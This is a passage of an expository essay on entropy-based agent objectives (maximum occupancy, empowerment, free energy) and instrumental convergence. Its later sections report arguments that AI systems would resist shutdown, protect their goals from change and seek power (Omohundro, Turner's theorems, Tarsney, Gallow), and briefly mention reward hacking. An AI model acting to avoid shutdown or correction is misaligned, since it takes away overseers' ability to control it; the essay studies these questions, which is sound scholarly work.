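Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this an implicit survival instinct. It follows from the mathematics but is weaker than the name suggests. With γ = 0.5, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the agent jumps one time in three. At any γ below 1, the agent has some probability of choosing a fatal action whenever one is available. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes the same pattern in controllers that have a task as well as an entropy bonus. These controllers limit the probability of actions that eventually leave few options but do not rule them out, since a total ban would itself remove some variety.

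Most real agents cannot see everything that matters to them. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the principle to such agents by making the agent's beliefs part of its state. Their agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It can check whether a source has food only by going there, and between visits it keeps a probability that each source has food. An agent with 3 units of energy and good reason to expect food nearby is therefore in a different state from one with the same position and energy but no such reason, and the same value equation still applies.

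### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv started from board games. In Othello, they noted, players discovered that having more legal moves tends to go with doing better. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for a version of this count that would work for any agent. Counting actions is not enough, they argued, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They turned to channel capacity, a quantity that engineers use to rate telephone lines and radio links. It is the most information that a received signal can carry about the one sent. In empowerment, the signal is a sequence of n actions and the receiver is the agent's own sensor after the last of them:

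empowerment = max I(A₁ … Aₙ; S after n steps)

Here I is the mutual information between actions and sensor reading, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for the action sequence.

Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. Noise reduces empowerment. For example, a room might have four exits with a button for each, where a button opens its own exit only 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If someone presses a button at random, each exit is still equally likely to open, so the outcome still has 2 bits of entropy, but empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.64 bits.

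Empowerment is zero when chance alone determines the outcome. If a room's only button opens one of six exits at random, with equal probability, the outcome has log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of entropy, but the occupant has no empowerment. In the table, the occupant presses buttons at random, and the third room has ten buttons that do nothing.

| Room | Entropy of the action | Entropy of the outcome | Empowerment |
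|---|---|---|---|
| One button rolls a die for six exits | 0 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Each of four buttons opens its own exit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Ten buttons do nothing | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A different room comes first in each column. With β = 0 and a one-step horizon, the maximum occupancy principle ranks the ten dead buttons first, because it counts choices whether or not they have any effect. Raising β increases the die's score, which passes that of the four exits when β is more than 0.77 times α. Only empowerment ranks the four exits first, the room most people would choose.

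The measures also differ in the corridor. The walker can reach any of the three cells within two steps from any starting cell, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits everywhere and gives no reason to prefer the centre. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a broader definition that covers the whole path, not just its last state. Empowerment in the corridor is then the logarithm of the number of paths, so the centre again has the highest value. In a world without chance, empowerment over whole paths therefore agrees with the zero-reward value of a state wherever different actions always lead to different states.

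*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment does not depend on the policy. A designer therefore needs another rule to turn it into behaviour, usually that the agent moves to the reachable state with the highest empowerment. Such an agent may stay where it has many options without using them. The maximum occupancy principle differs in practice mainly by rewarding the agent for using its options.

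### Control, learning and usefulness

We expect an agent to respond to the world as well as influence it. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. They use the same mathematics as for empowerment, with the direction reversed, so an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. In an interview with the podcast TalkRL, Abel illustrated this with two musicians. If Alice only repeats what Bob plays, she is highly plastic and he is highly empowered.

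Abel and colleagues prove that an agent cannot maximise both over the same period, because their sum has an upper limit set by the number of possible actions and observations and the length of the period. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse has the most to learn from watching it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light that it did not already know from its own actions. A mouse that maximised empowerment would go to the room where it controls the light and stay there.

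The conflict applies only within a single stretch of time, so an agent can learn first and take control later. It also disappears in worlds without chance, where plasticity on this definition is always zero because the agent's past actions already determine what it will see.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which a machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes, inspection and play. Inspection tells the agent at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the machine's display off. Play leaves the display on, and it responds to button presses by a rule the agent already knows. The live display gives 1 bit of empowerment on every second step and inspection gives none, so an agent that maximises empowerment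 never inspects. Yet an inspecting agent could reproduce everything a playing agent would see, because it knows the display's rule and still observes the alarm, while a playing agent can never recover what inspection would have told it. The maximum occupancy principle also leads to too little exploration in a separate example with five states and equal weights, where the best policy reads the one informative signal only a third of the time.

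These examples rule out the claim that keeping options open automatically makes an agent curious. Other work from 2026 addresses the weaker claim that it makes an agent capable. Csaky shows that an agent can have any amount of empowerment while learning nothing about the world, as when a robot controls a light switch but never finds out whether a latch is locked. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate empowerment to the ability to reach goals. If a person can reliably bring about whichever of N separate outcomes they want, their empowerment must be at least log₂ N bits. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can reach a particular goal. A panel of ten switches for ten lamps provides 10 bits, compared with only 2 for four exits, but it doesn't help someone who wants to leave. In the paper's simulations with random environments, the measures of empowerment and goal attainment rose and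 fell together, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

The result is relevant to both explanations. An agent that can serve many goals must have options, as utility maximisation would predict, but having many options doesn't guarantee that any of them is worth having. A designer has to specify something about what the options are for to distinguish the switches from the exits.

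### What the designer still chooses

A designer who leaves out the task reward must still describe the world, and the description affects what the agent does. Under the maximum occupancy principle, the designer has to list the actions, and adding nine copies of a useless button to a room makes it more attractive to the agent. Under empowerment, the agent's sensors determine which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result for an agent that sees only the page, but not for one that also feels its hands.

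Empowerment can also depend on the resolution of the measurement when quantities are continuous, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). Suppose an agent can either slide an arm to any point on a one-metre rail or set eight switches. If it reads the arm's position to the nearest centimetre, the rail provides 6.6 bits of empowerment and the switches are the better choice, at 8 bits. If it reads the position to the nearest millimetre, the rail provides 10 bits and is the better choice.

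The horizon, set by n for empowerment and by γ for the occupancy principle, also affects behaviour. On the ledge, the agent jumped one time in 513 at one value of γ and one time in three at another. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that empowerment depends only on what the agent's actions can reach within n steps. In an open grid it grows slowly as n increases, then rises sharply once n is large enough for the agent to reach an object it can move.

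Ending states affect behaviour even more. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' cart-and-pole simulation, the run ends if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of its track. Until then the agent always has the same five actions. Without those two rules, every state would have the value ln 5/(1 − γ) for α = 1, and the agent would push the cart at random. Any tendency to keep the pole up therefore comes from the decision to treat a tilt of more than 36 degrees as death. Their four-legged robot similarly "dies" when its torso touches the ground, although a real robot on its back could still move its legs.

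Whether the agent avoids death also depends on where the scale has its zero. In utility theory the zero point is arbitrary, but here ending states are worth exactly 0, so the agent avoids them only if staying alive scores more than that. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the agent stops avoiding death if the designer measures action entropy relative to an even choice among the available actions, as many algorithms do. Each step then scores at most 0, and the best policy is to act at random everywhere. With continuous actions, the choice of units also matters. The entropy of motor commands between −1 and 1 can be as high as ln 2 = 0.69, but if the designer rescales the same commands to between −0.25 and 0.25, it cannot exceed ln 0.5 = −0.69. With β = 0, an agent maximising this entropy would then do best to end the run at once.

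The last choice is how to set the weights. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to zero for simplicity, which is reasonable in a simulation. But β determines whether an agent is drawn to unpredictable places, and the principle doesn't specify its value.

A critic can fairly say that these choices amount to a goal. A designer who wanted the agent to find cheese could put a hundred idle buttons next to the cheese, and the agent would go there much as if it had a task reward. Klyubin and colleagues themselves call empowerment a "universal" utility function, meaning that its definition is the same for every agent and task.

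The reply is that most of these choices describe facts, so they can be right or wrong, unlike a preference. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared their agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the states they expect or prefer. They had to give that agent a preference about energy levels, and they assigned a low preference to zero energy. For the occupancy agent, they specified that an animal with no energy cannot move, and the agent avoided hunger as a result. The modeller does not choose an animal's muscles, senses or manner of dying, and nobody chose them to produce a particular behaviour.

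That reply works better for animals than for most of the simulations. The 36-degree rule is not a fact about carts, and it already contains much of the goal. Even for an animal, the facts don't determine γ and β. As with the mouse and the locking cage, the principle makes a testable prediction only if the researcher fixes both numbers before watching the animal. Otherwise, the same complaint applies to it as to an unrestricted utility function.

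## Rewriting utility as entropy and entropy as utility

An agent with no task reward, starting at the centre of the three-cell corridor, takes each of its seven two-step paths with equal probability. Two of the paths end in the right-hand cell, so the agent ends there with probability 2/7, or 29%. If the agent likes the right-hand cell, we can represent that preference by counting each path that ends there four times. The total is then 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, and the probability of ending on the right rises to 8/13, or 62%. The agent still uses all seven paths, and its goal appears in the calculation only as the weight of 4.

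With weights like this, researchers can write utility maximisation in the mathematics of thermodynamics. They can also treat entropy as a utility, since it is a number that an agent can maximise. Each translation seems to make one principle a special case of the other.

### Utility minus the cost of changing behaviour

The weight of 4 is the exponential of a utility of ln 4 = 1.39. In general, the probability of a path is

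p(path) = p₀(path) × exp(β U(path)) / Z

Here p₀ is the agent's default behaviour, before it considers its goal. U is the utility of the path, β sets how strongly utility affects behaviour, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, show that this rule gives the highest possible value of

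expected utility − (1/β) × divergence from the default

The divergence is a relative entropy, which Kappen used to penalise steering. In physics, a system's free energy is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy. If we treat utility as negative energy and 1/β as a temperature, maximising the expression above is equivalent to minimising a free energy. When the default gives every path the same probability, penalising departures from it also rewards varied behaviour.

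With β = 1, the best policy in the corridor is a compromise (figures rounded):

| Behaviour from the centre | Expected utility | Divergence from the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the default | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| End on the right 8 times in 13 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Always end on the right | 1.39 | 1.25 | 0.13 |

If β doubles, the weight becomes 16 and the agent ends on the right 86% of the time. If β halves, the weight becomes 2 and the agent ends there 44% of the time. At β = 0 the agent ignores its goal, and as β grows without limit it becomes an ordinary utility maximiser.

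Ortega and Braun interpret β as a measure of effort. In their example, a person draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. More draws bring the result closer to the highest number in the urn, but each extra draw helps less than the one before. The result looks random to an observer, although the person follows a fixed rule. Ortega and Braun prove that as the number of draws grows, the distribution of the best draw approaches the exponential formula, with β corresponding to the number of draws. Randomness is a sign of limited thinking in this account, whereas it is the agent's goal under the maximum occupancy principle, which uses almost the same mathematics.

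Ortega and Braun also give the cost a physical meaning. Squeezing a single gas molecule into 2/7 of its box takes at least 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work at room temperature. A coin, a door or a train could record the same information by its position, but turning a train takes far more work than turning a coin, so Ortega and Braun give each device its own exchange rate between information and energy. The "temperature" in the decision formula therefore need not be a physical temperature.

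Todorov (2009) applied the same form of cost to control problems. At each step, this cost is the sum of a state cost, which depends on the system's current state, and an entropy term, which is the divergence between the controller's chosen movements and the system's passive dynamics, meaning what the system would do if left alone. The state cost represents the goal and can be any function, so the entropy term doesn't limit what the goal may be.

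The default can also hide a goal. Only the product of the default and the weight can be inferred from behaviour, so an agent that has no preference but ends on the right 62% of the time by habit looks exactly like one that prefers the right-hand cell and whose default gives every path the same probability. Grytskyy and colleagues use this equivalence to absorb a default policy into the reward. Even the tendency to keep options open depends on the default. An agent with no goal favours the centre on its first step if the default gives every path the same probability, but if every move has the same probability, it stays with probability 1/3 and has no preference for the centre.

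### Acting as inference

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the exponential formula by having an agent assume that its actions turned out well and infer from this what they were. Levine attaches an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "optimal", to each step and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. Rewards must be zero or negative so that this probability never exceeds 1. In the corridor, we can give a reward of 0 to the two paths that end on the right and −ln 4 to the other five. A path that ends on the right is then certain to be optimal, and any other path has a 1/4 chance. Given that the agent's path was optimal, the probability that it ended on the right is 2 / (2 + 5/4), which is 8/13 again.

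Levine concedes that the exponential may at first seem a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it because it leads to a natural result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a modelling assumption that nobody has derived from first principles. The goal therefore comes from the modeller, who wrote it in as a reward and then chose a formula that returns sensible behaviour, rather than from the laws of probability.

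The translation also goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can accept a guaranteed reward of −1 or toss a coin for either 0 or −10. The toss has an expected reward of −5, yet an agent that follows the inference exactly takes it 58% of the time. Assuming that everything turned out well makes it likely that the coin gave 0, so the agent plans as if it could count on that luck. Levine corrects this by letting the inference change the agent's actions but not the odds of the coin. The agent then takes the toss only 2% of the time.

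*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) criticises the method for a different reason. An agent that has never pulled a lever should be unsure whether pulling it is the best action, but the exponential of a reward does not measure that uncertainty. The paper concludes that the usual approach does not validly infer which actions are optimal, and that the resulting agents can do badly even in simple tasks that require a lot of exploration.

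### Utility as code length

Efficient codes give shorter strings to more common messages. In Morse code, the common letter e is a single dot, while the rare letter q takes four symbols. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a post by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong (johnswentworth, 2021), uses this fact to rewrite expected utility in terms of information.

Suppose a mouse assigns utility 2 to cheese, 1 to a crumb and 0 to nothing. Raising 2 to each of these powers gives weights of 4, 2 and 1, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An efficient code for those probabilities needs 0.81 bits on average to record cheese, 1.81 for a crumb and 2.81 for nothing. Each extra unit of utility shortens the record by one bit, so a mouse that maximises its expected utility also minimises the expected length of a record of what it gets.

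That expected length is the entropy of what the mouse gets plus the divergence between those outcomes and the target probabilities. If the mouse always gets cheese, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 0.81 bits, so the expected length is 0.81 bits. If it gets cheese, crumbs and nothing in the proportions 4 : 2 : 1, the divergence is 0 but the entropy is 1.38 bits. The utility maximiser always takes the cheese, while an agent with an entropy bonus of the right size follows the proportions and gets cheese four times in seven.

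Higher entropy is therefore worse for the agent in Wentworth's translation but better in the free-energy formula. Wentworth also describes utility maximisers as making the world look like a particular model. That description is exact only if the agent cannot change the entropy of the outcome, or if we add extra variables to hold it constant.

One reader of the post asked how code lengths, which cannot be negative, could represent a utility with no upper limit, such as a wish for ever more paperclips. Wentworth replied that such cases need infinitely long codes, whose lengths we can still compare with a common reference point. The commenter localdeity objected that the equivalence holds only in a "degenerate sense". For example, an agent might hate a randomly chosen quarter of the states of a world that takes 100 bits to describe, and like the rest equally. Getting everything it wants would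 shorten the description only to 99.58 bits, so the world would be barely more compressible even though the outcome matters greatly to the agent.

### Entropy as a reward

An agent that maximises empowerment is maximising a number, so in a broad sense it has a utility function. The quantity it maximises determines whether a designer could express its aim as an ordinary reward, one that depends only on the present state and action.

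| Quantity | What determines it, for a given horizon | Ordinary reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The state | Yes |
| Causal path entropy | The state | Yes |
| Unpredictability of the world's response | The state and action | Yes |
| Unpredictability of the agent's own choices | The policy | No |

Grytskyy and colleagues write the last of these as an intrinsic reward. The agent receives −α log π for an action, where π is the probability its policy assigns to that action. Less probable actions bring a larger reward, so the same action in the same state can bring different rewards under different policies.

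*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no ordinary reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. If the mixture is optimal, the three moves must be equally good, so always playing rock is optimal too. An agent that values its own unpredictability also violates the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as each of them. Such an agent may be indifferent between going left and going right, yet prefer tossing a coin to either.

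We can still score every policy and say that the agent prefers higher scores, but we learn little from such a utility function over whole policies about what the agent wants from the world. A taste for variety therefore adds something to the standard theory. It is hard to detect, because Ortega and Braun's hurried agent also varies its choices. Extra time should make the hurried agent more consistent but leave the variety-seeking agent as varied as before.

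### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. David Silver and colleagues went further in 2021 and hypothesised that "reward is enough", meaning that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. This reverses Wissner-Gross's account, in which the pursuit of particular goals is a side effect.

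Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some simple tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, meaning one that ignores everything before the present step. For example, a mouse walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and its owner wants it to use opposite levers in the two rooms. Left-right and right-left are equally good policies, while left-left and right-right are both bad. Each pair of policies uses every lever exactly once, so the good pair and the bad pair earn the same total whatever rewards the owner assigns. The owner therefore cannot make both good policies earn more than both bad ones. A similar problem affects the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

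Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, usually with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets at a time for a matching reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them.

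In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They start from preferences over histories, or sequences of observations and actions. If the reward may depend on the entire history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough, because a designer can reward the agent at each step with whatever that step adds to its utility. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. If an agent prefers one continuation to another by some margin, adding the same first step to both must multiply that margin by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the added step. The owner of the mouse breaks this rule by preferring the right lever after a left and the left lever after a right, since multiplying by such a number cannot reverse a preference.

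Memory solves some of these problems. If the mouse's state includes the lever it pulled last, a Markov reward can express the task. The same approach works for an agent that dislikes variable income. Chance first gives it 0 or 1, and then it chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it picks the opposite of what chance gave it, so it has to remember the first result. A limit on an average, such as an accident rate, is harder. Mixing a dangerous option with a safe one can bring the average under the limit and reverse the agent's preference, which breaks independence.

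Other goals violate the completeness condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent two aims that the agent cannot compare. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. An agent may have no view about which of two things is better without thinking them equally good, but a single number can represent only the judgement that they are equally good.

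In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it produces to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. They list eleven ways to write down a goal and classify eight, including limits on averages, sensitivity to risk and temporal logic, as able to express more than Markov reward.

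On this view, rewriting a utility function as path weights or code lengths changes how it is expressed but not what it means. The new form can still be useful. In Abel and Ho's example, "cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less", although the two goals call for much the same behaviour. But rewriting the function cannot show that the agent wanted something else.

### The free energy principle

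The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle attempts to bring utility and entropy together. It treats an organism as having a model of the sensations it should expect. The surprise of a sensation is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and free energy is an upper limit on surprise. The organism can lower free energy by revising its beliefs to fit the world or by acting so that the world fits its expectations. Kiefer, in *Entropic motivation and the roots of agency*, likens the first to belief and the second to desire.

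Suppose a mouse's model assigns 90% probability to being fed and 10% to being hungry. Being fed then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and being hungry 3.32 bits, so avoiding surprise has the same effect as maximising a utility function that rates being fed 3.17 units higher. This is Wentworth's code-length translation, though Wentworth wrote in the post that Friston had probably already said it all.

Agents in Friston's framework plan using expected free energy, which measures how far a plan's likely observations fall from the preferred ones, minus the information the plan would provide. These agents may therefore explore before they eat. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the framework as empowerment with an added constraint on preferred states.

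In a review of Wentworth's post, Leon Lang raised the well-known puzzle of why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't go and sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Lang suggested that people may start out predicting a desirable world. Someone who expects meals and company would find a lifetime in the dark very surprising.

That answer works, but it puts the goal into the expectations. A starving mouse in an empty maze should forecast hunger, but under the theory it must "expect" food, or it would have no motive to search. The word "expect" covers both what the mouse thinks will happen and what it wants. Unless a researcher measures the wants separately, the right choice of expectations can make the principle fit a mouse that seeks food, one that starves itself or one that runs in circles. For the same reason, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to give their active inference agent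 a preference about energy.

### Reward as a constraint on entropy

In Kiefer's account, the motivation of living things consists of maximising entropy under constraints, one of which is reward. He compares an organism to a fire, where someone arranges the kindling and logs but the burning drives itself. In the talk, he calls entropy the "carrier wave" of agency, like the steady radio wave that a station modulates to broadcast a programme.

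One of Kiefer's reasons is that the entropy term is universal, whereas utility differs from agent to agent. Another is that some activity, such as a well-fed cat toying with its prey, seems to have no further goal. He admits that this is so far more an intuition than an argument. He also fairly states the opposing view, that motivation always has a target because it means seeking something the agent lacks.

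The corridor shows a difficulty with the argument from universality. The entropy term is the same whether the agent prefers the left-hand cell or the right-hand one, so only the weight explains why it goes right. The entropy term does explain why the agent still ends elsewhere five times in 13, which the weight does not.

The mathematics also doesn't determine whether utility or entropy is the aim and which is the constraint, because, as Ortega and Braun note, the same probabilities solve both problems. This behaviour has the highest entropy of any that ends on the right 8 times in 13, and no behaviour with that much entropy ends on the right more often. We can therefore call the agent an entropy maximiser limited by utility or a utility maximiser limited by entropy.

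Kiefer argues that in living tissue, random fluctuations in small parts influence the decisions of the whole animal. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations so that every bit is reliably 0 or 1. Even its "random" numbers usually come from a fixed procedure that produces the same sequence whenever it is given the same starting value. He concludes that today's AI systems lack motivation of their own, and he connects this with reward hacking, in which a program scores highly in a way its designer did not intend.

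This claim is about hardware, and the formula does not imply it. Simulated agents that maximise entropy run on ordinary digital computers, and Kiefer cites their exploratory and apparently goal-directed behaviour to support his view. If that behaviour appears without relying on physical fluctuations, it is weak evidence that fluctuations drive it in animals. Reward hacking does not clearly separate machines from animals either. Kiefer notes that people also stimulate their own pleasure centres with drugs or electrodes, though he thinks they can have grounds for stopping, unlike a pure reward maximiser.

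### What a rewriting can explain

Like an unrestricted utility function, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning can fit almost any behaviour. We can observe how often the agent takes each action in each state and set the reward for that action to the logarithm of its probability. With α = 1, the sum in the soft value equation is then 1 in every state, so every state has a value of 0 and the best policy is the one we observed. This method works for any policy that gives every available action a nonzero probability. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021) cites related work in which many different objectives, including some with no connection to the free energy principle, are equivalent to minimising a divergence.

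A fit therefore counts as evidence only if the model could have failed. In the corridor, two adjustable weights can match any probabilities for the three final cells. But a model whose weights depend only on the final cell also implies that the two paths to the right-hand cell are equally common, at 4/13 each. If the agent nearly always moves first and waits afterwards, that model is wrong. Its defender could add a reward for arriving early, but that introduces another adjustable number, and the defender would then have to show that the new model predicts something else.

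Even the weight of 4 has more than one explanation. An agent that likes the right-hand cell with a utility of ln 4 ends there 62% of the time. So does an agent with no preferences and a longer horizon, if a door in that cell makes four onward paths available where the other cells have one. Its calculation gives 2 × 4 + 5 = 13 as well. A habit of going right could produce the same figure. To tell the three apart, a researcher has to change the situation. Suppose the right-hand cell contains both a piece of cheese and the door:

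| Reason for ending on the right 62% of the time | More time to choose | Cheese moves to the left-hand cell | Door closes, leaving one onward path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cheese but chooses in a hurry | Rises | Falls to 15% | No change |
| Keeps options open | No change | No change | Falls to 29% |
| Has a habit of going right | No change | No change at first | No change at first |

Psychologists already use a version of the cheese test to separate goals from habits. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a researcher moves the water that a rat has learned to find in a maze. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little retraining, researchers take this as evidence that the water was a goal for the rat.

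## Which comes first, the goal or the options

Creatures with very different goals often want the same things. A novelist, a surgeon and a burglar, for example, all want money, health and free time. Moving a rat's water can show that the rat has a goal, but it doesn't explain this overlap. The usual explanation is that these things help with almost any goal, whereas Wissner-Gross argues that the goals themselves are a means of keeping more possible futures open.

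### From goals to options

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the goals-first argument with a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. They include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their utility functions unchanged. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the case for self-protection. A robot plays no chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, even if nobody built in a fear of death.

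*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. An agent that cared only about its options would not object, since liking checkers does not reduce what it can do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence. It holds that some means raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's "wide range" is vague, and later researchers tried to replace it with a count.

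### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces a red door and a blue door. The red door leads to room A. The blue door leads to a hall, from which the agent can enter room B, C or D. Once it enters a room, it can never leave. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the utility of each room independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each room is equally likely to be the best of the four. The best room is therefore behind the blue door with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms off the hall, the probability would be 99%.

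Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The lead author is the AI researcher Alexander Turner, not the Turner who simulated flocks. He told the podcast AXRP that the work grew out of a puzzle in an earlier project. He had penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals, and the agent then walked around a box instead of pushing it irreversibly into a corner, although nobody had specified that the box mattered. Turner could explain only informally why random goals should protect things that people value. He thought that abilities tend to rise and fall together, as when an agent dies and can no longer achieve anything.

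The theorems use a formal definition of power. The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. The hall also has higher empowerment, at 1.58 bits against 0 for room A, though empowerment is calculated without rewards.

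The symmetry argument removes the need to choose a distribution. Suppose we assign utilities of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four rooms, which we can do in 24 ways. The 10 falls on room A in 6 of them and on a room behind the blue door in the other 18. The same count holds for the highest of any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, meaning most rearrangements of any given reward function. Their theorems guarantee only that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of options as the smaller one.

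The main condition is that the larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one. This means that swapping some states for others turns everything the agent could do in the smaller set into something it could do in the larger. Here, swapping A and B is enough. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in and follows the best possible policy.

Delays can break the symmetry. Suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hall is so long that discounting halves the value of the rooms beyond it. The blue door is then the better choice with probability only 3/8. Turner and colleagues' more widely applicable theorem avoids the problem by considering agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, since a delay does not lower that average. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown if it is a single state they can never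 leave and many other final states are available.

Even then, the state with more power may be the worse choice for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the move to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3. Numbers like these arise if a slow lift serves three floors and a quick staircase serves two of them. The agent needs the lift only when the best floor is the one the staircase doesn't reach.

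### Agents that are not optimal

Few real agents follow the best possible policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Each utility function that ranks death best has two counterparts that rank a fruit best, made by swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. They prove that if each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n counterparts that lead to the larger set, with no counterpart counted twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the two-door example, n is 3.

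The theorem covers some agents that nobody would describe as seeking power. An agent that picks one of the four rooms at random also goes through the blue door three times in four. An agent can therefore tend towards the side with more outcomes without having an interest in options, or any goal at all.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. If the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, leaving the first room is optimal for most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside it. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the room, and changing the reward function could not get it out. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning methods will in general be more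 retargetable, and therefore produce agents that seek power more consistently.

Turner has questioned the step from rewards to goals. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, a reward function may not describe what a trained agent wants. Reward changes the agent's network during training, but this does not ensure that the agent will try to obtain reward in new situations. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the agents that training would produce. Turner also told AXRP that people may not be well described as maximising an objective, except in the trivial sense that any behaviour maximises something.

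### What random goals leave out

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general argument that survival is useful. A dead agent can bring about only one future, in which it does nothing. A living agent could bring about much the same future by doing nothing, and usually has other choices too. An agent with a randomly drawn utility function is therefore more likely to choose survival than death if survival requires no sacrifice.

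In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects Tarsney's assumption that a living agent can reproduce the outcome of its own death by staying idle. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. Sia may care whether it is dead or merely idle, and then it cannot get the same outcome by staying alive. If its only goal is to end its own life, it will take the first opportunity. Tarsney's argument fits goals about the outside world, such as making paperclips, better than goals about the agent itself.

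Gallow also proves that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two, provided the distribution of utilities is symmetric. Suppose a machine, not the agent, picks one of the three rooms behind the blue door. The value of that door is the average of three utilities, which is equally likely to be above or below the utility of room A. The probability that the agent should take the blue door is now 1/2. The door's earlier advantage came entirely from the agent's chance to choose a room later.

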